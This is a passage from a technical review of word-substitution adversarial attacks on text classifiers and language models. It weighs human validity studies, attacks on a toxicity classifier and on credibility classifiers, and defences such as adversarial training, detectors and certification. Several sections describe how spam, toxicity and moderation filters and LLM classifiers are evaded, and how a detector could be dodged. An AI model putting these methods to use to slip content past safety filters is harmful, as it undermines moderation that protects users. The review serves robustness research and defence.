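| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
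| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every substitution in a text would be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, their estimate is

P(all acceptable) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ.

For TextFooler, the chance that a single changed word preserves meaning (q) is 0.24, so a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of keeping its meaning, a text with two has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the numbers of changed words, "BERT is Robust!" estimates that meaning survives in about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. The paper therefore claims that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

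The formula treats the substitutions within a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. Acceptable ones could cluster because, for example, some texts contain many words with good synonyms. Suppose every attack changed six words. If the substitutions were independent, the pass rate would be 0.24⁶, or about 0.02%. With the same ratings of single words, the pass rate would be 24% if 24% of the texts contained only acceptable substitutions and the rest contained none.

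Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous, since readers should be harder on a text with several changes than on one change at a time. That is plausible, but Morris and colleagues got higher ratings for whole texts. Their workers, who saw the changes highlighted, rated TextFooler slightly above the neutral point, while Hauser and colleagues' ratings of single substitutions fall below it.

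They also point out that most of the attacks choose their last substitution for sentence similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. This makes the estimate too high for texts with many changes. But when an attack changes only one word, that change is also the last substitution, so the average q probably understates its quality. One-word attacks contribute much of the total in the formula, so this error may well outweigh the other.

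The samples are small too. TextFooler's 24% has a margin of error of about eight points, and BAE's 3% is based on three substitutions. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In a trial of a related task, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, and Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining that a replacement can fit the sentence without preserving its meaning.

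This test requires every substitution to preserve the meaning, so even a correct estimate of 4% wouldn't be the share of valid adversarial examples. The "enhance our service" review would fail the test even though its label stays the same. This is why TextFooler can pass only 4% of the time here while Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants still gave 86% of its texts the right sentiment.

### Whether readers notice the changes

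When Li and colleagues' workers compared the two versions of a text, they found CLARE's more fluent and grammatical in 42.5% of answers and TextFooler's in 8.9%, and chose neither in 48.6%. Readers who saw the texts one at a time distinguished less between the two methods. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants judged 55.9% of CLARE's texts and 61.5% of TextFooler's to be computer-altered, a gap that could be due to chance.

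Overall, participants flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 69% of the time, nearly the same as in Morris and colleagues' test. They flagged 87% of the altered texts that they rated least clear, compared with 26% of those they rated clearest.

When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4% of them, a little more than twice the rate expected by chance. Picking the same number of words at random would find roughly 23% of the altered words on average, because the attack changed roughly 23% of the words in this part of the survey. When participants didn't know the number, they found 45.3% of the altered words in the texts they had already flagged.

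Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammatical errors don't make readers suspicious, but they may have misread their data. The question in their questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "no" means the participant found an error, but they treat "yes" as meaning that. Participants flagged 73.0% of the texts for which they answered "no" and 44.6% of those for which they answered "yes". If the printed wording is right, grammatical errors do raise suspicion, as one would expect.

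This reading would also resolve a contradiction in the results. The paper reports that CLARE had the highest rate of grammatical errors when participants saw the texts alone (53.8%), but the lowest rate of added errors when they also saw the originals (16.4%). The pattern is reversed for BERT-Attack. If 53.8% is actually the share of CLARE texts that participants found grammatical, both results favour CLARE.

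### Undoing the substitutions

Hauser and colleagues argue that attacks succeed largely by using words that are rare in the classifier's training data. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced appeared there 736 times, while the median substitute appeared 18 times.

1. During training, they made an altered copy of each text by replacing up to 40% of its words, starting with the most important. The substitutes were random neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine of at least 0.5, and less similar words had a higher chance. The classifier learned from both versions.
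2. When the trained classifier received a text, they made eight random variants by replacing 40% of the words other than stop words. They added up the classifier's scores for the eight variants and chose the label with the highest total.

The table gives attack success rates. PWWS and BERT-Attack ran with the added word-similarity limit of 0.5, which had already removed many of their successes.

| Attack | Dataset | No countermeasure | Altered training copies | Copies and random variants |
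|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AG News | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| | Yelp | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| PWWS | AG News | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| | Yelp | 33.3% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Attack | AG News | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| | Yelp | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one point. But the attacks searched only for texts that fooled the classifier without the random variants. Hauser and colleagues then checked which of these texts still fooled it after the second step. An attacker who queried the complete system could discard edits that the random variants undo. Hauser and colleagues expect this to remain difficult because the random scores would make the search less reliable, but they didn't test it.

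The recovery of the old labels also complicates their argument about meaning. If an edit had turned praise into criticism, replacing other words at random shouldn't often bring back "positive". The old label usually did return, which suggests that much of the evidence for it was still in the text. This is only indirect evidence, since a classifier can miss a change in meaning that a reader would notice.

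Hauser and colleagues also changed TextFooler's similarity test to compare each version with the original text instead of the previous version. With the same threshold and no countermeasure, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

### Examples that pass a check by readers

Some adversarial examples do survive human checking. Wang and colleagues collected them for Adversarial GLUE, or AdvGLUE, which covers sentiment, duplicate questions and three tasks about how two texts relate. CLARE was not among the 14 attacks. A text from an automatic word-level attack had to pass these tests:

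1. It had to fool all three target classifiers, although the attack had aimed at only one of them.
2. The attack could have changed at most 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five trained workers had to agree on its label.
4. Their label had to be the original one.

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead the human annotators. The detailed results don't support this, because the automatic tests removed most of the texts before any worker saw them. The table shows what happened to the successful attacks on short film reviews, including those by TextBugger, which introduces typing errors.

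| Attack | Failed to fool all three | Too many words changed | Readers disagreed | Readers chose another label | Kept | Pass rate among texts shown to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 37% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 48% |
| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 78% |

Readers rejected about 16% of TextFooler's successes and never saw another 75%. The last column is calculated from the others. On the remaining four tasks, the pass rate was 22% to 43% for TextFooler and 17% to 32% for BERT-Attack.

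These pass rates may not hold for the discarded texts. The limit on changed words probably removed some of the worst texts. The requirement to fool three classifiers may have kept bad texts in, because when an edit changes a text's correct label, every good classifier should change its answer too, and this is counted as being fooled.

The texts that passed the filter still caused many errors. DeBERTa, which averaged 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tasks, scored 65.1% on the texts from TextFooler and 68.0% on those from BERT-Attack. Wang and colleagues had selected texts that fooled related models, so these scores don't indicate how often a new attack would succeed, but they show that the classifier has real weaknesses even after doubtful labels are removed. The filter also let through unnatural wording, such as "far smaller funny".

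### Whether an attacker needs natural text

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that altered text has to look natural as well as keep its label, because fake news and phishing messages must still convince people after getting past a filter. They give the example of a fake news story about "Donald Hobo", which is unlikely to mislead anyone. But they accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's goal.

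Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, question whether attackers with a practical purpose need to hide their changes. They offer Advbench, a benchmark of security-related tasks, as a new starting point for research. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a catalogue of attacks that alter spelling, requires only that ordinary readers can still decipher the altered text, as they can with "Adversarial attacs rae harmless".

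A spammer might well accept odd wording, since a customer can still follow an advertisement that reads "purchase inexpensive tablets hither". An abusive message can also hurt its target even if the target can tell that a program has changed it. Both attackers, though, need human readers to give the altered text the same label as the original. An advertisement that no longer offers anything for sale is no longer spam, even if it gets past the filter.

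Naturalness matters more when a person reviews the messages, or when developers want to know how a classifier will handle ordinary customers, who don't write phrases like "viva television". Automatic scores measure the same things whatever the purpose. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Advbench to test an attack on detectors of disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information, and measures text quality by sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammatical errors. A spam message could do badly on all three and still sell its product. The language models used as judges in *From Insight to Exploit* and *LBA* rate similarity, consistency or intelligibility, so their scores don't establish whether the original label still applies either.

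## Tests on moderation classifiers and large language models

Most of the experiments so far used film reviews and news stories, but attackers with a practical purpose are more interested in evading spam filters and moderation systems. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested EDA, WordNet replacement and CLARE on the toxicity classifier of the Perspective API, an online service that scores comments by their likely effect on a conversation.

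### Random edits and CLARE against Perspective

The comments came from CivilComments, a collection of forum comments in which crowd workers had marked five types of toxicity: identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit language. Lal and colleagues held out one type at a time and drew 25 toxic comments that did not belong to it. They then used each method to alter these seed comments, aiming to produce comments of the held-out type that Perspective would fail to flag.

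The table shows the share of altered comments that Perspective missed when identity attacks were the held-out type. Polyjuice rewrites text with GPT-2, and the last two methods use PaLM 2, a large language model.

| Method | Missed by Perspective |
|---|---|
| EDA | 2.0% |
| WordNet replacement | 6.0% |
| CLARE | 8.0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% |
| Rewrite | 48.2% |
| Self-Refine | 57.2% |

None of the comments from EDA, WordNet or CLARE both got past Perspective and belonged to the held-out type.

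According to the paper's text, WordNet replacement succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the results support this only for identity attacks. When each of the other four types was held out, WordNet's success rate was between 12% and 20%, and the average over all five was 14.4%.

Lal and colleagues scored only 50 altered comments per method, so the rates for EDA, WordNet and CLARE correspond to one, three and four comments. Even if the 50 comments were independent, CLARE's true rate could be from about 2% to 19%, so the order of the three methods may be due to chance.

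### Whether the classifier guided the edits

The paper doesn't make clear whether these three methods were used as attacks or as data augmentation. All three came from the TextAttack library, which the paper describes as changing "the most predictive words". That suggests a search guided by the classifier. But the paper also describes EDA's edits and WordNet's replacements as random, and TextAttack offers both methods as augmentation recipes.

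The results also suggest that Lal and colleagues ran augmentation recipes rather than attacks. They drew ten samples of 50 comments for each method and report the average and spread. The spread is exactly zero for EDA, WordNet and CLARE, as expected if each method produced only 50 comments and every sample contained all of them. Each seed would then have two altered comments. An augmentation recipe can return two copies of a text, while an attack normally returns one.

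If CLARE did run as a guided attack, a rate of 8% would mean that Perspective resisted it far better than BERT did in Li and colleagues' tests, where CLARE flipped 79% of the labels on AG News. If it ran as augmentation, 8% is the chance that one unguided copy gets through. Suppose that chance were the same for every comment and every copy. By the formula for repeated draws, 50 copies would then include at least one success with probability

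1 − (1 − 0.08)⁵⁰ ≈ 98%.

At the other extreme, all the successes might come from a few comments that Perspective scores as only just toxic, and further copies of the rest would achieve nothing. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, so it provides little evidence of how well Perspective would withstand a guided attack.

The comparison with language models is also uneven, because Rewrite and Self-Refine are designed to evade detection and random edits are not. Lal and colleagues conclude that language-model methods succeed about 30 percentage points more often than word substitution, but part of that gap probably comes from this difference in aim.

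The success rate could be too high for every method, for two reasons. It counts every altered comment that Perspective misses, so a seed comment that Perspective had already missed could add successes even if the edits had no effect. It also counts any altered comments that are no longer toxic, which Perspective is right not to flag. Free rewriting is more likely than swapping a few words to remove whatever made a comment toxic.

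### Credibility classifiers and the BODEGA score

In the CheckThat! 2024 shared task, research teams competed on the same data to attack classifiers that assess credibility. The 2,231 texts covered five problems: biased news, propaganda, fact-checking, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. The organisers supplied BERT and a recurrent network (BiLSTM) as targets from the start, and added RoBERTa as a surprise target in the test phase.

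The task used the BODEGA score, which multiplies three numbers for each text:

BODEGA(x, x′) = Con(x, x′) × Sem(x, x′) × Char(x, x′).

- Con is 1 if the classifier changed its label and 0 if it did not.
- Sem is a similarity score between 0 and 1 from BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how close two texts are in meaning.
- Char measures how much of the spelling survives. If lev(x, x′) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns x into x′, then

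  Char(x, x′) = 1 − lev(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|),

  where |x| is the length of x in characters.

The final score is the average over all texts, including those on which the attack failed. This prevents an attack from scoring higher by succeeding only on easy texts, which is possible when quality is measured on successes alone.

The spelling term can score an edit that reverses the meaning above one that roughly preserves it. Changing "The food was good" to "The food was bad" takes three character edits and gives a Char of 1 − 3/17 ≈ 0.82, while changing it to "The food was excellent" takes nine and gives 1 − 9/22 ≈ 0.59. Only Sem can correct for this, and only if it scores the second edit much higher than the first.

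*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes one team's entry. The team's synonym attack used a greedy search to replace words with their neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and used TextFooler on the texts where that search failed. The team then tried CLARE on three of the five problems. Each cell gives the BODEGA score and the success rate.

| Problem | Target | Synonym attack | CLARE |
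|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | BERT | 0.64; 95% | 0.68; 97% |
| | BiLSTM | 0.65; 93% | 0.65; 94% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.49; 82% | 0.62; 93% |
| Fact-checking | BERT | 0.74; 95% | 0.80; 100% |
| | BiLSTM | 0.75; 93% | 0.80; 98% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.71; 93% | 0.80; 100% |
| COVID-19 | BERT | 0.66; 85% | 0.73; 91% |
| | BiLSTM | 0.72; 88% | 0.73; 91% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.67; 97% | 0.73; 99% |

CLARE raised the BODEGA score by 0.06 on average. Most of the gain came from flipping more labels, since the BLEURT score improved by more than 0.02 in only two of the nine rows. Lewoniewski and colleagues did not run CLARE on biased news or rumours because it took too much time and computing power. Those two tasks use news articles and Twitter threads, so the comparison leaves out long documents, on which CLARE needs the most queries.

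### What the annotators found

Human annotators judged whether each altered text kept the original meaning, changed it or made no sense. Lewoniewski and colleagues report that only 11% kept the meaning, although average BLEURT scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86.

They then examined a subset of the individual changes. About half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed the statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

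BLEURT and the annotators differ partly because BODEGA scores a long text by averaging the scores of its sentence pairs. If one sentence in six is reversed in meaning and scores 0.4 while the other five are unchanged and score 1, the text gets 0.9. Lewoniewski and colleagues note that their texts average six sentences and argue that most of the meaning therefore survives.

That defence works better for some of the five problems than for others. The bias label of a news article depends on the outlet that published it, so one false detail does not change the label. In fact-checking, the label records whether the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence is that *Grease* had no soundtrack and the attack reverses the claim, "refutes" becomes the right answer, and a classifier that gives it has not made a mistake. Many of the successes in CLARE's 100% success rate against BERT and RoBERTa on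 fact-checking are therefore probably correct answers.

### Language models that give no scores

A large language model can classify a text if the user supplies it with a list of possible labels and asks which one applies. The model replies in words, and commercial services often don't provide the score for each label that TextFooler and CLARE need in their usual form.

One way round this is to ask the model how confident it is. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to use the model's stated confidence in place of label probabilities. Another attack in the paper substitutes synonyms, swaps words or deletes them. For a substitution, it samples five synonyms and keeps the one that lowers the stated confidence most, if any does. These attacks can also alter the instructions or worked examples that accompany the text.

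Other attacks do without confidence altogether. They either prepare the altered text on different classifiers or learn from the label alone.

### SEP-Attack: examples made on other classifiers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, exploit the tendency of a text that fools several classifiers to fool others too. Their attack works on a group of surrogates, which are classifiers that the attacker controls, and contacts the real target only at the end. Let Mₙ(x, y) be the score that surrogate n gives to label y. The attack tries to lower the weighted margin

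δ(x, y) = Σₙ wₙ [Mₙ(x, y) − max over z ≠ y of Mₙ(x, z)],

which is large when the surrogates clearly favour the right label y and negative when they lean towards another.

1. The attack picks four sets of weights wₙ that differ strongly from one another, so that the resulting texts don't all exploit the same surrogate.
2. For each set, it ranks the words by deletion and substitutes the synonyms that lower δ most. It deliberately changes more than the permitted amount of text, then restores original words until the text is back within the limit of 0.15. It does this ten times, which gives 40 candidates in all.
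3. It tests small variations of each candidate on the surrogates and prefers candidates whose variations also have a low margin. A text that works only in one exact wording is less likely to fool a different classifier.
4. It sends the best ten candidates to the target and succeeds if any of them changes the label.

The table compares the success rates of SEP-Attack and HAWR, an older transfer attack that applies general word-replacement rules. A third method, which transfers TextFooler's texts, had success rates between 9% and 17%.

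| Target | AG News, HAWR | AG News, SEP-Attack | Yelp, HAWR | Yelp, SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18.8% | 38.7% | 12.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.6% | 32.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

GPT-3.5 labelled 95.0% of the Yelp reviews correctly before the attack and about 34% under attack. BERT did worse against SEP-Attack, which flipped 93.0% of BERT's labels on Yelp and 58.8% on AG News. The large models may be more robust, but BERT also resembles two of the surrogate models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and adversarial texts probably transfer more easily between similar models.

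SEP-Attack also gets ten attempts at each text, so its success rate with a single attempt would probably be lower than the table shows.

Liu and colleagues report no sentence similarity, perplexity or reader judgements, so it is unclear how many of these successes are valid. Their printed examples, from attacks on BERT, vary in how well they preserve meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "extraordinaire" in a film review leaves the praise intact. In another review, "good performances" become "adequate performances" and an "engaging" story becomes an "implicate" one, which removes much of the praise. In a news story about jobs, the employers' "organisation" becomes "organisms", which changes the meaning.

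### LBA: learning from the label alone

*LBA* presents a label-only attack of the same name. It starts by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can. After that, it tries to improve the text while keeping the label wrong.

At each step LBA picks one of the changed words and proposes another synonym. It decides whether the proposal deserves a query by comparing the new text x′ with the current one x\*:

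α = min(1, [π(x′) g(x\* | x′)] / [π(x\*) g(x′ | x\*)]).

Here π is the product of two estimates, one reflecting how often changes at that position have featured in earlier successes and the other reflecting the text's quality. The factor g uses sentence similarity to favour texts close to the original. A high α makes a query more likely, but the choice is partly random, so the attack can try some weaker proposals and avoid getting stuck. Computing α needs no query to the target.

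*LBA* reports tests on 500 texts per dataset, with limits of 50 queries for MR and 200 for Yelp. The last two columns show the share of words LBA changed and the lowest share changed by any of three rival label-only attacks.

| Target | Dataset | Success rate, all attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MR | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% |
| | Yelp | 63.1% | 12.9% | 27.9% |
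| Vicuna 7B | MR | 96.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| | Yelp | 74.7% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| "GPT-4o" | MR | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% |
| | Yelp | 50.7% | 22.3% | 31.4% |

The quotation marks are needed because the paper gives the model's full name as a "mini-tts" version of GPT-4o, which is a small text-to-speech model. It isn't clear, then, which model answered the queries.

All the attacks have the same success rate because they start with the same random substitutions and succeed once these change the label. The methods differ only in how well they improve the text afterwards. The success rates therefore measure random synonym replacement with up to 50 or 200 queries, which changed about half of the "GPT-4o" labels on Yelp but required heavy editing. Even after LBA's improvements, about 34 of the 152 words in an average Yelp review were new.

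LBA's texts also scored better than those of competing attacks on sentence similarity, perplexity and number of added grammar errors. On Yelp reviews altered to fool Llama 2, perplexity was 123, compared with 346 for the best competing attack. But during its search, LBA optimises a quality estimate that is a weighted sum of the same four measures used in the comparison. Its lead would be more convincing on a measure that it had not optimised.

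Human readers provide one such measure, though only for texts made to fool BERT. Ten volunteers correctly identified the sentiment of 70.4% of LBA's short film reviews and 90.6% of its long ones, slightly more than for any rival method. If they did equally well on the short reviews that fooled "GPT-4o", and only the reviews they read correctly counted as successes, the success rate would fall from 71.7% to about 50%. The true figure is probably lower, since LBA changed 20% of the words in those reviews and only 12% in the short ones the volunteers read. However, readers also mislabel some unaltered reviews, and *LBA* does not report how often.

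GPT-4o's labels for texts altered to fool BERT show a similar split. On Yelp reviews, it gave the original label to 98.4% of the unaltered texts and 94.7% of those altered by LBA. On short film reviews, the figure fell from 91.5% to 66.2%. People also had trouble with the short reviews, so many of GPT-4o's "errors" there may be reasonable readings of a text whose sentiment has changed.

Some of the examples are clearly valid but easy to notice. In a favourable restaurant review, LBA changed the description of the service from "top notch" to "top buttocks", and Llama 2 changed its label for the review to negative.

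### When a language model writes the altered text

In *From Insight to Exploit*, language models rewrite the whole text and revise it in response to the target's answers, for up to eight rounds. The same models score each rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the attack accepts only rewrites that score at least 6 from Llama-3-70B or 7 from GPT-4o. The tests covered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. The more elaborate of the paper's two attacks changed 61% to 100% of Llama-3-70B's labels and 47% to 97% of GPT-4o's, depending on the dataset.

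PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model follows fixed instructions for typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases, succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts against either model. *From Insight to Exploit* takes this as evidence that minor edits do not easily mislead modern models. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with LBA's results unless the search for effective edits matters. PromptAttack doesn't adapt its edits to each text, while LBA keeps substituting synonyms until the label changes or the queries run out. The tasks also differ, and the unchanged words in spam or abuse may contain more clues to the label than those in a short film review.

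The rewritten texts differ much more from their originals than word-level attacks usually allow. Average sentence similarity was between 0.46 and 0.65 for GPT-4o, depending on the dataset, and fell to 0.10 for Llama-3-70B on hate speech, while CLARE's minimum is 0.7. *From Insight to Exploit* shows how misleading this measure can be with two sentences that score 0.82, although one calls a project "a complete success" and the other calls the same project "a complete failure".

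Even with a better measure, the labels would still be in doubt. The paper acknowledges that its rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. If a rewrite has removed the abuse, the classifier is right to let it through. The highest success rate against GPT-4o, 96.8%, was on hate speech, where this problem is most likely to matter. Some of the rewritten spam had also lost its links and telephone numbers, although a spammer could put them back.

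### Which models the tests cover

Word substitution changed labels assigned by every large language model in the tests of SEP-Attack and LBA. Most of those models are small or old: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Liang and colleagues' label-only experiments also covered Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. In LBA's tests, GPT-4o resisted better than the two 7B models, and the attack had to change more words, which suggests that stronger models are less vulnerable to small edits.

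The tests of SEP-Attack, LBA and the rewriting attacks don't include Claude models, Gemini models, or OpenAI models from the GPT-5 generation or later. They also don't include CLARE attacks on large language models. A researcher could test CLARE on an open-weight model such as Llama, which can supply the label probabilities CLARE needs, but this would take several thousand queries per text.

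## Retraining classifiers and proving them robust

If a classifier is vulnerable to word-level attacks, developers can retrain it on altered texts. In data augmentation, the choice of edits doesn't depend on the classifier. In adversarial training, an attack searches for edits that fool the current classifier, which then trains on the edited texts with their original labels. Developers then repeat the attack on the updated classifier, because fixing some weaknesses may leave or create others.

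### What random edits do for a classifier

Wei and Zou report that EDA raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 points with 500 training texts and 0.8 points with the full training sets. They measured these gains on unaltered test texts, not on texts edited to cause errors.

A classifier can become more accurate and remain almost as easy to fool. If its accuracy rises from 85% to 88% but an attack still flips 90% of its correct predictions, its accuracy under attack rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%.

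Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested augmentation under favourable conditions. For each training text, they added four copies with random synonym substitutions, drawn from the same set the attack would use. They then ran a version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. On IMDB film reviews, augmentation raised a convolutional network's accuracy under attack from 7.9% with ordinary training to 35.2%.

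Random copies helped, but they cover very few of the versions an attack can produce. The median IMDB review in this experiment had 10³¹ permitted versions. Even with up to 64 copies per text, augmentation didn't make the network highly robust. Augmentation worked better on SNLI, where the attack could change only one of two short sentences. There it raised a simple network's accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 68.5%.

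### Training on adversarial examples

Li and colleagues retrained BERT with adversarial examples from CLARE. This lowered the attack's success rate by 18.0 points and accuracy on unaltered texts by only 0.2 points. CLARE had flipped between 66% and 98% of BERT's labels in their earlier tests, so after a fall of this size, the attack would still succeed on roughly half the texts or more.

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell much more when Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to train an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, against TextFooler. It dropped from 77.30% to 61.85%, while accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%. TextFooler's success rate, calculated from these figures, fell from 97% to 52%.

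Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many texts come from attackers. Per 100 texts, the retrained LSTM makes about 15 more mistakes if none come from attackers and 27 fewer if all do. If all mistakes matter equally, retraining is worthwhile only when more than about 36% of texts come from attackers. For BERT and CLARE, the threshold is a little over 1%, assuming that BERT was about 95% accurate to begin with.

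A lower attack success rate can also be misleading. Adversarial training gives every altered text its original label, even if the edit has made that label wrong. If an edit turns "The food was good" into "The food was bad" and the label stays "positive", a classifier trained on it may learn to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad". The attack would then succeed less often, even though the classifier had become worse. Such wrong labels may also have contributed to the LSTM's loss of accuracy.

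Adversarial training is slow because the attack has to run repeatedly. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) speeds it up with A2T, an attack that uses gradients to rank the words. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained with A2T also resisted other substitution attacks better. This is evidence that protection against one attack carries over to others, but only among attacks that replace words.

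*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), which introduced the TextDefender benchmark, compares defences under the same attack limits. Of the methods tested, FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy on AG News and IMDB, both with and without an attack. It shifts the word vectors slightly during training instead of substituting words from a synonym list, so its protection depends less on where a particular attack gets its substitute words.

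*Single Word Change Is All You Need* (2024) focuses on attacks that change one word. Its training method, SP-Defense, reduced the success of the paper's own one-word attack by about 30% for BERT and 21% for DistilBERT. It also reduced the success of attacks that change several words, perhaps because many of them succeed mostly through one influential word. But one-word training can't prepare a classifier for every combination of edits.

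### Where the protection stops

*CERT-ED*, a paper on a certified defence, cites Morris and colleagues' TextAttack experiments as evidence that adversarial training helps less against attacks that weren't used in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied this problem with a wider range of attacks in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Their models score text instead of labelling it. Retrievers and rerankers score passages by relevance to a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers.

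One attack edits an irrelevant passage with words from a masked language model until the passage ranks first or the attack reaches 512 edits. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives results for rerankers. Each failure counts as 512 edits in the average number of edits.

| Training | Masked-word edits: success | Masked-word edits: average number | Inserted sentence: success |
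|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 88 | 21.1% |
| Random changes to characters and words | 90.7% | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip (substitutions chosen by gradients) | 91.4% | 111 | 21.8% |
| Inserted content | 95.9% | 83 | 0.2% |
| Several methods combined | 92.4% | 116 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on one kind of word edit made it harder to fool with other kinds, but did not protect it against inserted sentences. Training on inserted content nearly eliminated that weakness, but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with word edits. The combined method kept most of both benefits and slightly improved the reranker's ranking of ordinary passages.

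The masked-word attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in every row. Tamber and colleagues argue that the limit on edits must be high because a low one makes models look more robust than they are. A defence that only forces an attack to make more edits can therefore seem very effective in an experiment that allows few edits.

However, the number of edits also makes it doubtful that these successes are valid. After 80 or 100 edits guided by the reranker's score, an irrelevant passage may have become relevant to the query, and ranking it first would then be correct. Inserting an unrelated sentence is a cleaner test because it doesn't make the passage more relevant, so the score should not rise.

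### Detecting replaced words

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and screen the texts it receives. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps, using ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has substituted.

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious words.
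3. It queries the classifier with the original and the masked text, and compares the scores for the label that the classifier gave the original.
4. If the two scores differ by more than about 0.3, it flags the text as adversarial.

The last step relies on adversarial examples being fragile. Masking a few odd words in an ordinary text usually barely changes its score, but masking the words that caused a wrong label often undoes the error. Hauser and colleagues use random variants to exploit the same fragility and recover the original label.

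The next table compares this method with two simpler detectors on AG News. One uses GPT-2 perplexity, and the other replaces rare words with common synonyms and observes the effect. Each figure is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
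| Perplexity | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Rare words | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

The simpler detectors did much worse on BAE, whose words fit the context, and on TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler. RTD-Guard did about equally well on all four attacks. It may also work against CLARE, because ELECTRA was trained on replacements from a masked language model. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on CLARE, whose merges leave fewer words for a detector to examine.

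False alarms limit the detector's usefulness in practice. When it is allowed to flag 10% of ordinary texts, it catches 97.5% of TextFooler's texts on AG News. If one text in 1,000 were adversarial, then among 100,000 texts it would flag about 98 adversarial ones and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right.

The adversarial texts in this comparison also came from attacks that targeted only BERT and weren't designed to avoid words that ELECTRA would flag. An attacker who knew about the detector could run ELECTRA too and discard the candidates it flags. This would leave fewer words to choose from, but the results don't show how many attacks would still succeed.

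### What a failed attack leaves open

Each of these defences could fail against a better attack. To rule that out, a developer needs a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier gives every permitted version of a text the same label.

Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly in all their permitted versions. An attack can't usually measure it, because a failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. A certificate can't usually measure it either, because the method of proof may be too crude for a text that is in fact safe. Together they give a range:

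certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A hypothetical classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. An attack flips 30 of those labels, so accuracy under attack is 60%. For 45 of the remaining 60 reviews, a proof shows that no allowed edit can change the label. Robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 60%, with 15 reviews undecided. If a longer search flips eight of these, the upper limit falls to 52%, but no attack within the same rules can push accuracy below 45%.

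### Interval bounds over a synonym set

Jia and colleagues certify classifiers against synonym substitution. Each word has a set of permitted replacements, and an attacker may replace any number of words. The method calculates limits on the classifier's output that hold for all the resulting texts at once.

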